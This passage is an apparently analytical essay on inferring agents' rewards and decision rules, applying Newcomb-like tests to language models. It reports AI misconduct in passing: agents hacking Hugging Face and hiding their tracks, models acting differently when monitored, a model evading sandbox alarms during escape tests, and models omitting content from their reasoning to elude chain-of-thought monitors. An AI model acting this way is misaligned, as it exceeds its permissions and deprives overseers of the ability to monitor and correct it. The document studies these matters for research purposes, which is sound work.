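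The restriction still helped in experiments. Fu and colleagues generated small random environments with 16 states, 4 actions and a reward in only one state. The version with state-only rewards recovered the true reward, and its policy remained optimal after they changed the dynamics. The version with action rewards did only slightly better than acting at random. In another test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on the recovered state-only reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for a direct copy of the original behavior.

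The true rewards in these tests fit the restriction to state-only rewards. If an agent values an action itself, as Carl does, a state-only reward misdescribes what the agent values, even when the environment meets the conditions.

### Two planners in the same two rooms

So far, the observer has known how the robot plans. Now suppose that the robot may be far-sighted, with a γ of 0.9, or may care only about the reward for its current step. The table shows how often each version goes right under two different rewards:

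| | Far-sighted robot | Short-sighted robot |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.9 for going left | 71% | 71% |
| Reward of 1 for being in the sun | 71% | 50% |

With the action penalty, the two planners behave identically. The far-sighted robot's future prospects are the same whichever way it goes, so only the immediate penalty affects its choice. With the state reward, the short-sighted robot has no reason to prefer either direction, because it gets the reward for its current room whatever it does. An observer who knew that the reward depended only on the room could therefore conclude from the 71 percent that the robot was looking ahead.

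Cao and colleagues note that many inverse methods implicitly assume a short-sighted agent. Such a method would correctly predict the robot's behavior in these rooms and attribute it to a dislike of going left.

Even with the state-only restriction, an observer cannot distinguish every pair of planners. A robot with a γ of 0.45 would also go right 71 percent of the time if the sunny room were worth 2 more than the shaded one, since 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 × 1. The restriction also depends on what counts as part of the state, much as outcome-only utility depends on what counts as part of the outcome. If the state includes the robot's last action, a reward for having just gone right is a state-only reward. In the original rooms, the robot is in the sun exactly when it has just gone right, so the observer would need the rewiring to tell which of the two it values.

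### Planner and reward pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a *planner* as any function that turns a reward into a policy, so it includes the agent's decision rule and all its biases, as well as how far ahead it looks. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help identify its reward, because a planner can specify what the agent does in all of them.

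A robot that always goes right fits at least these three pairs:

- It has no reward, and its planner tells it to go right whatever the reward is.
- It gets a reward for going right, and its planner maximizes the immediate reward.
- It gets a penalty for going right, and its planner minimizes the immediate reward.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. Any such program can produce the policy with a little extra code that applies the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs above requires only the policy and a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the minimum length.

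A realistic description of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, and the policy alone doesn't contain this information. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture and support it with informal arguments, such as that people disagree about what is rational in Allais's problem. The result also requires a programming language in which operations such as reversing a reward are short. It is more certain that simplicity doesn't distinguish a sensible pair of reward and planner from its exact opposite, since reversing both takes very little code.

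This limits what simplicity can establish about Edith. EDT with money as utility is a simpler description of her than CDT with Vera's bonuses. But it is equally simple to describe her as wanting as little money as possible and choosing the act with the lowest EDT score. Someone who tried to help her based on that description would try to make her poorer. If we assume that she maximizes either the CDT or the EDT score, we exclude planners that ignore or minimize utility, but some utility would still fit whatever she did. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they cannot derive these assumptions from behavior.

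Most inverse methods assume that people's preferences stay consistent over time, but Skalse and Abate describe someone whose preferences change. Buying a gym membership gives her a reward of −1, exercising then gives −16, and the later benefit gives 30. She discounts *hyperbolically*, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys. Once she has the membership, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An observer who assumed exponential discounting, which keeps preferences consistent, would not expect her to buy a membership she was never going to use, and could wrongly infer that she finds buying memberships rewarding.

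Skalse and Abate prove that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot recover enough about the reward of such an agent to identify its best policy, even with unlimited data. Other researchers try to measure particular departures from rational planning, such as limits on attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers agents whose beliefs about the world are also uncertain. It aims to find all the actions that an AI system might take in a new situation, consistent with its past behavior. This may be more useful than choosing a single planner and reward when an observer only needs to know whether an agent would do something dangerous.

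### An overseer who scores actions

Choosing an agent's reward does not necessarily avoid these difficulties, because the calculation of the reward can contain a decision rule of its own. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, analyzes agents that choose actions to maximize a score from an overseer. The overseer, which may be a person or a program, represents the reward function in reinforcement learning. It scores each action by estimating the resulting utility, which here can be money.

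If the overseer sees how much money the agent gets in Newcomb's problem, the overseer no longer has to estimate anything, so the score equals the money. A CDT agent will then take both boxes and an EDT agent will take one, as usual.

Now suppose that the overseer sees only which act the agent chose, because the money goes into an investment that the overseer can't observe. It has to estimate the payoff from the act. An overseer who uses EDT's conditional probabilities scores one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000. One who uses CDT's probabilities scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's act causes its score, and the contents of the opaque box no longer affect the score, so CDT and EDT agents both choose the act with the higher score. These are the resulting choices:

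| | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer sees the money | Both boxes | One box |
| Overseer sees only the act and uses CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Overseer sees only the act and uses EDT | One box | One box |

If the overseer learns something from both the act and the world, both decision rules can matter.

An overseer who accepts CDT cannot both score the agent accurately and train it to take both boxes. After the agent has taken one box, causal and evidential theorists agree that the box probably contains a million dollars, so 990,000 is the most accurate estimate of what the agent earned. But if the overseer uses accurate estimates as scores, she will train the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both, she has to score one-boxing at 500,000, which is less than she expects the agent to have earned.

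The scores from an overseer who uses EDT equal CDT's scores with Vera's bonuses added. In a person, an exact match would be a coincidence, but an overseer who calculates conditional expectations produces it by design. So if such an overseer may have trained an agent, an exact match with EDT is much weaker evidence about the agent's own decision rule. The overseer could also give a fixed reward for one-boxing, regardless of its consequences, which would give the agent a bonus like Carl's.

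Oesterheld considers only single decisions by agents that already understand their situation and try to maximize their score. He leaves open which decision rule, if any, describes actual reinforcement learning algorithms. For such agents, an observer can test whether a one-boxing agent follows EDT itself or relies on an overseer who does. Before the agent chooses, the observer tells it that the overseer will see how much money it receives and score it by that amount. An agent that follows EDT will still take one box, while one that follows CDT will switch to taking both.

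## Whether trained language models can be assumed to value only outcomes

If an observer knew that a language model valued only money, a single Newcomb problem could show that the model did not follow CDT. Language models learn to predict text, and companies then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks. An observer might argue that this training rewards results, so the models should value results. The observer might also argue that assuming models value only outcomes gives the simplest account of their behavior, or best predicts it in new situations.

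All these arguments depend on a narrow meaning of "outcome", which covers what a model's act leaves behind, such as a repaired program or a sum of money, but not how the model brought it about.

### Training on results

In one common kind of training, a model tries to fix a faulty program, and the developer's software then tests the fix. The model gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The reward doesn't depend on how the model made the fix, so if the model preferred one method but another passed the tests more often, training would tend to weaken that preference.

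Some models do pursue results at the expense of rules. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks. Agents that gave great weight to staying within their permissions would not have done this. The OpenAI agents may still have given it some weight, but not enough to outweigh whatever they were trying to achieve.

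Rewarding a model for results can also make it like certain acts. As the robot with two rooms showed, a reward for reaching a state and a penalty for an action can lead to the same behavior. Suppose running the tests before submitting a repair raises a model's success rate from 60 to 90 percent. Training will then favor models that run the tests, whether they want a working program or just like running tests. An observer could tell these models apart by giving them a program that someone had already checked, because only the model that liked running tests would have a reason to run them again.

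A bigger weakness in the argument from training is that developers train models to follow rules about how to behave, as well as rewarding them for results.

### Rules of conduct

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists several red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying the models can override. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, deceive people to escape oversight, or resist being shut down.

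Some of the rules distinguish between ways of reaching the same result. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a model working on its own must have an agreed stopping condition and may not continue past it without new authorization. If a model reaches that point with a report almost complete, it may finish the report only with new authorization, even though the report would be the same without it.

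Hennis also describes a clause under which a model must fail at its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. As Reuters puts it, the model has to consider any violation a failure. This redescribes the outcome, because completing the task no longer counts as success if the model broke a rule to do it.

A fixed penalty for breaking rules would not deter a model if the task were valuable enough. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of completing a task if it breaks a rule and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. If completing the task is worth S, breaking the rule gains the model 0.6S on average, before any penalty. A penalty of 60 would deter it only if S were below 100. But if every violation is scored as a failure, worth 0, the model gets 0 for breaking the rule and an average of 0.3S for obeying it, so it obeys however valuable the task is.

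A model could treat taking both boxes the same way. It would then take one box no matter how much money the clear box held, so an observer could not find an amount T* at which it switched. None of the rules above mentions Newcomb's problem, but a model might extend what it has learned about honesty or restraint to it. The draft also forbids collusion to evade oversight, which might make a model less likely to cooperate with a copy of itself, even in a harmless prisoner's dilemma.

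The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make biological weapons. These constraints limit what Claude itself may do, but don't give it the goal of preventing other people from making such weapons. If someone would succeed in making the weapon with or without Claude's help, a model that valued only whether the weapon gets made would have no reason to refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec also includes rules about particular kinds of behavior, alongside broad objectives.

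These documents show what developers want from their models, and developers may want it because of the consequences. Microsoft presumably wants its models to accept shutdown because it worries about what they might do otherwise. But a model trained to follow the rule could come to value the act of complying, whatever the developer's reasons.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct is not evidence about the company's current models. Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) reports that the company is not yet training models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. Hennis adds that the code covers only Microsoft's own family of models, not others it hosts.

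Training on rules could also produce a model that values only outcomes but has learned that breaking the rules leads to correction. Such a model would obey when it expected someone to notice and might not obey otherwise. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. This behavior is easier to explain if the models obey to avoid correction than if they value obedience for its own sake. However, a model might also behave differently because it takes monitoring as a sign of what its developers want.

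### Simplicity and whole histories

A simple count illustrates the argument from simplicity. With ten outcomes and five acts, a utility that depends only on outcomes needs ten numbers, while one that can give every combination of act and outcome its own value needs 50. A utility that adds a fixed bonus for each act needs only 14, since one of the five bonuses can be set to zero. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to doubt an arbitrary act-dependent utility but only a weak reason to doubt one like Carl's.

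The shortest description on paper may also not be the easiest for a model to learn. Language models learn from huge amounts of text in which people praise promise-keeping and condemn greed. A model that already represents these ideas may need little further training to act on them.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more basic problem. He argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* explains that an agent's utility function could always rank its actual history, the complete record of what it observed and did, above every other history. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to a history of constant twitching and 0 to any other.

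Knowing what the robot would do in other situations doesn't solve the problem. An observer can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which each of the robot's actions is the one it would take, and 0 to the rest. If the robot's behavior involves no randomness, it will always get 1.

Shah argued against the idea that a capable AI system must be goal-directed because it maximizes expected utility. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his reasoning, any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument but holds that it overlooks an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

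The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. A history includes the agent's acts, so if whole histories count as outcomes, an observer can say that every agent values only outcomes without predicting whether any of them would take one box. The claim has predictive content only if outcomes exclude the act, so excluding it needs its own justification.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what coherence arguments imply. She defines goal-directed behavior as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Coherence arguments typically show that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose things they value. For example, an agent might pay a cent for each of three swaps and end up with the fruit it started with. But if it valued the history of swapping, it would have no reason to stop.

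One reply to Shah is that training would remove this taste. If the reward depends on what the agent has at the end, each round of swaps costs it three cents, and training will favor agents that don't make them. This argument relies on facts about training, not on coherence or simplicity. It is a good reason to expect models not to have preferences over histories, but only where those preferences lower the reward during training. A model that liked taking one box would lose no reward if its training included nothing like Newcomb's problem, so training on results would not remove that preference.

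### Predicting behavior in new situations

It is easier to check whether the assumption predicts behavior well. For example, it predicts that a model trying to produce a working program will look for another way to repair it when its usual method fails. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, state-only rewards also transferred better to changed environments, although the true rewards in those experiments depended only on the state.

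The best-known evidence that language models have something like a utility function comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025). Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences models stated in their choices across a wide range of scenarios fit a single utility function and obeyed expected utility theory. More capable models had more consistent preferences, which they took as a sign that the models were forming value systems and not just repeating opinions.

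Consistent preferences can still depend on acts, as Carl's do. A direct test would offer a model different acts that lead to the same result. For example, the model could choose between telling patients the truth about a treatment and lying to them, when ten patients would recover either way. If it valued only recoveries, it would be indifferent between the two.

If the model preferred telling the truth, the observer could measure how strongly. Suppose it was indifferent between telling the truth when eight patients would recover and lying when ten would. If the penalty for lying were fixed, it would be worth two recoveries, and the model would rather lie and have 100 patients recover than tell the truth and have 80 recover. If the penalty grew with the stakes, the model might still be indifferent. Its answer to this second choice would show whether the value resembled Carl's bonus or a problem-dependent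 one, at least if the model's answers matched what it would do. They might not, because a model gives up nothing by saying that it would tell the truth.

AISI tested models by telling them to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. 凤凰网科技 reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64 percent of runs. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

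An observer who assumed that the model valued only completing its task, or that it had an absolute rule against breaking out, would not have predicted both the refusals and the attempts. The model may have refused because it disliked the act, but it may also have expected a successful escape to cause harm, or been trying to look safe in a test. To find out whether it disliked the act itself, the testers would have to vary the harm and the chance of detection while keeping the act the same.

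### Newcomb-like questions for language models

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some of its questions test capability and have a correct answer, while others test attitudes on which decision theorists disagree. Among the models available then, more capable ones tended to give answers more favorable to EDT.

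Kundu and colleagues reproduce a few of the questions. In one, two exact copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, and the second doesn't observe the first's move. A model that recommends cooperating may be reasoning evidentially, or it may value cooperation or think that each copy cares about what happens to the other. The answer supports EDT only if the observer can rule out these values. More capable models give evidential answers more often, but this too may reflect their values, because they may also have had more training in cooperative behavior.

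In another question, a gene causes both heart attacks and waking up late, and the model has to say whether waking up late causes heart attacks. This helps check the model's causal beliefs. If it answered yes, the observer could not assume it understood that taking only the opaque box doesn't put money in it.

In a third question, Alice has to decide whether to buy a sleep mask before she faces Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In this version, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines it, the predictor puts the million in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box upon seeing the million there. Edith would take both boxes if she saw the million, so a good predictor will usually leave her second box empty.

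Suppose the predictor fills the boxes after Edith decides whether to wear a mask, and it forecasts what she will do with the mask on. Without the mask, she expects $11,000. With it, she faces the ordinary problem and expects $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the mask. Carl would take one box whether or not he could see the million, so he has no use for a mask.

Kundu and colleagues also use the questions to measure how similar two models are, by counting how often they give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree 34.1 percent of the time. A pair that agreed 67 percent of the time would be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement, since (0.67 − 0.341)/(1 − 0.341) is about 0.5. Some of this agreement would come from capability questions, and two models may both answer those correctly but still choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma. A model told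 that it was "67 percent similar" to its partner could easily overestimate how much its own choice indicated about its partner's.

Another difficulty appears in a study of *steering vectors*, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make some behavior more likely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines one such behavior, a "one-box tendency," with two instructions. One tells the model to answer as someone who values trust in predictive systems, cares about long-term outcomes and always takes one box. The other describes someone who wants immediate, guaranteed rewards, doubts predictive systems and takes both.

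The two people described in the instructions differ in what they value, how patient they are and how accurate they think the predictor is. Neither instruction mentions CDT or EDT. If a vector made from this contrast increased one-boxing, it might have changed the model's values or beliefs without changing its decision rule. A better pair of instructions would describe two people who care only about money, think the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and differ only in whether they count their choice as evidence about what is in the box.

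None of these studies measured how much money it takes to make a model switch to two boxes across several predictor accuracies and prizes. Kundu and colleagues came closest with prisoner's dilemmas that varied both the similarity of the players and the payoffs, but their results do not rule out a bonus that depends on both.

### Using a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This might provide information that their choices don't. If a model wrote that the opaque box was probably full given that it was taking only one box, that would be some evidence that it uses EDT. If it wrote that taking both would be greedy, that would be some evidence that its utilities depend on the act.

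In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommend monitoring such reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warn that the method misses some misbehavior and may stop working as developers change how they build models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* is the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

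One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes. Comparing 990,000 with 11,000 is far easier, so a model could follow EDT in Newcomb's problem without writing anything about probabilities.

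Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. That limit may not matter for Newcomb's problem, which may need only a few sentences to answer. However, AISI tested models that were explicitly told to omit something, and gave no figures for how often models do so in ordinary use. Its results are a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone, but they don't show that a model's stated reason for taking one box is usually false.

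The words in a model's reasoning may be hard to interpret. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports observations by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, who reads models' reasoning as part of his work. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became much more common. Schoen estimates that they had roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. If someone later asked a model in conversation why it kept writing "illusions", the reply would be that it had not used the word.

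In one prisoner's dilemma, a model used "Myself" as a name for the running copy of itself, and reasoned that Myself could defect because it would collect the reward and then disappear. This reasoning seems to consider only the model's own payoff and ignore what its choice indicates about the other player. But an observer might misread what the model meant by the word, and one remark doesn't show how the model would reason if the other player were a copy of it.

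An observer can test whether a model's stated reason affected its choice by deleting the reason and letting the model continue from the edited text. For example, a model might write that it wants to be trustworthy and then take one box. If it still takes one box without that sentence, the sentence was probably not needed for the choice. If it switches to two boxes, the sentence did affect the choice, though perhaps only because text about trust tends to lead to one-boxing in the model's training data.

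### A model that says it values trustworthiness

Suppose a model faces the standard problem, takes one box and explains that it wants to be an agent others can trust. This explanation is only weak evidence that the model values the act itself. If 90 percent of one-boxing models that value the act would mention trust, and 60 percent of those that follow EDT and care only about money would too, the explanation would raise the odds that the model values the act by a factor of only 1.5. Models trained extensively to be trustworthy may often mention trust whatever their reasons for taking one box.

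The observer should first ask for the model's credences. The answer might be that the opaque box has a 99 percent chance of being full if the model takes one box and a 1 percent chance if it takes both, and that the choice has no effect on the contents. The observer can then pose three variants, each with one change to the standard problem. In the first, the predictor tosses a coin. In the second, the clear box holds $100,000 instead of $1,000. In the third, both boxes are transparent and the million is visible.

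| Explanation of the original choice | Coin toss | $100,000 in clear box | Million visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT, cares only about money | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT, bonus of $5,000 for one-boxing | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT, bonus of $5,000 only with a skilled predictor | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| CDT, bonus of (2q − 1)M | Both boxes | One box | One box |
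| Absolute rule against taking both boxes | One box | One box | One box |

Every row has a different pattern, but other explanations can produce the same patterns. An EDT agent with a $5,000 bonus would take one box in all three problems, like an agent with an absolute rule. The observer could tell them apart by putting $10,000 in the clear box and having the predictor toss a coin, since only the agent with the absolute rule would still take one box.

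There is a more serious alternative explanation for the choices in the fourth row. Under some alternatives to CDT and EDT, agents should follow the policy they would have wanted to adopt before the predictor examined them. An agent that followed such a rule and cared only about money would make the same three choices as the agent in the fourth row. The third problem can therefore show that a model is not simply following EDT with money as utility, but not that it values one-boxing itself.

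The observer can also vary how much trust is involved. Before filling the boxes, the predictor's owner could ask the model to promise to take only one. A promise should make a model willing to give up more money to be trustworthy, but if the predictor's accuracy stayed the same, it would make no difference to an EDT agent that cared only about money. The clear box would have to hold close to the amount at which the model switches to taking both, because a promise can't increase one-boxing in a model that always takes one box.

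A model may also place no value on imaginary dollars, in which case even a slight preference for one-boxing could make it look as if it followed an absolute rule. The observer could offer the model different sums with no predictor involved and see whether it takes the larger one, or could replace the dollars with points that the model is instructed to maximize. If the money would go to a user instead, being trustworthy might just mean earning the user as much as possible, which gives the model no separate reason to take one box.

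Each question should be in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier statement about trust may repeat its choice just to be consistent. Changing the story would also help, since models have been trained on many discussions of Newcomb's problem and may recall a familiar answer. The instructions from the business deploying the model should stay the same throughout. Microsoft's draft, for example, ranks those instructions above the user's preferences, so changing them could change which acts the model favors.

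A model might also take one box because it expects the person reading its answer to approve. To remove this reason, the observer could tell the model that nobody will read its choice or its reasoning, and that a program will report only how much money it won. The model may not believe this, so the observer would also have to ask whether it does.

Suppose the model then took both boxes after the coin toss, one box when the clear box held $100,000, and both boxes when it could see the million. EDT with money as utility would fit these choices, and the model's remark about trust would explain little. If it made the opposite choice in each problem, the remark would be a better guide to its reasons, and the choices would fit CDT with a fixed bonus worth between $1,000 and $100,000. The observer could narrow that range by changing the amount in the clear box.
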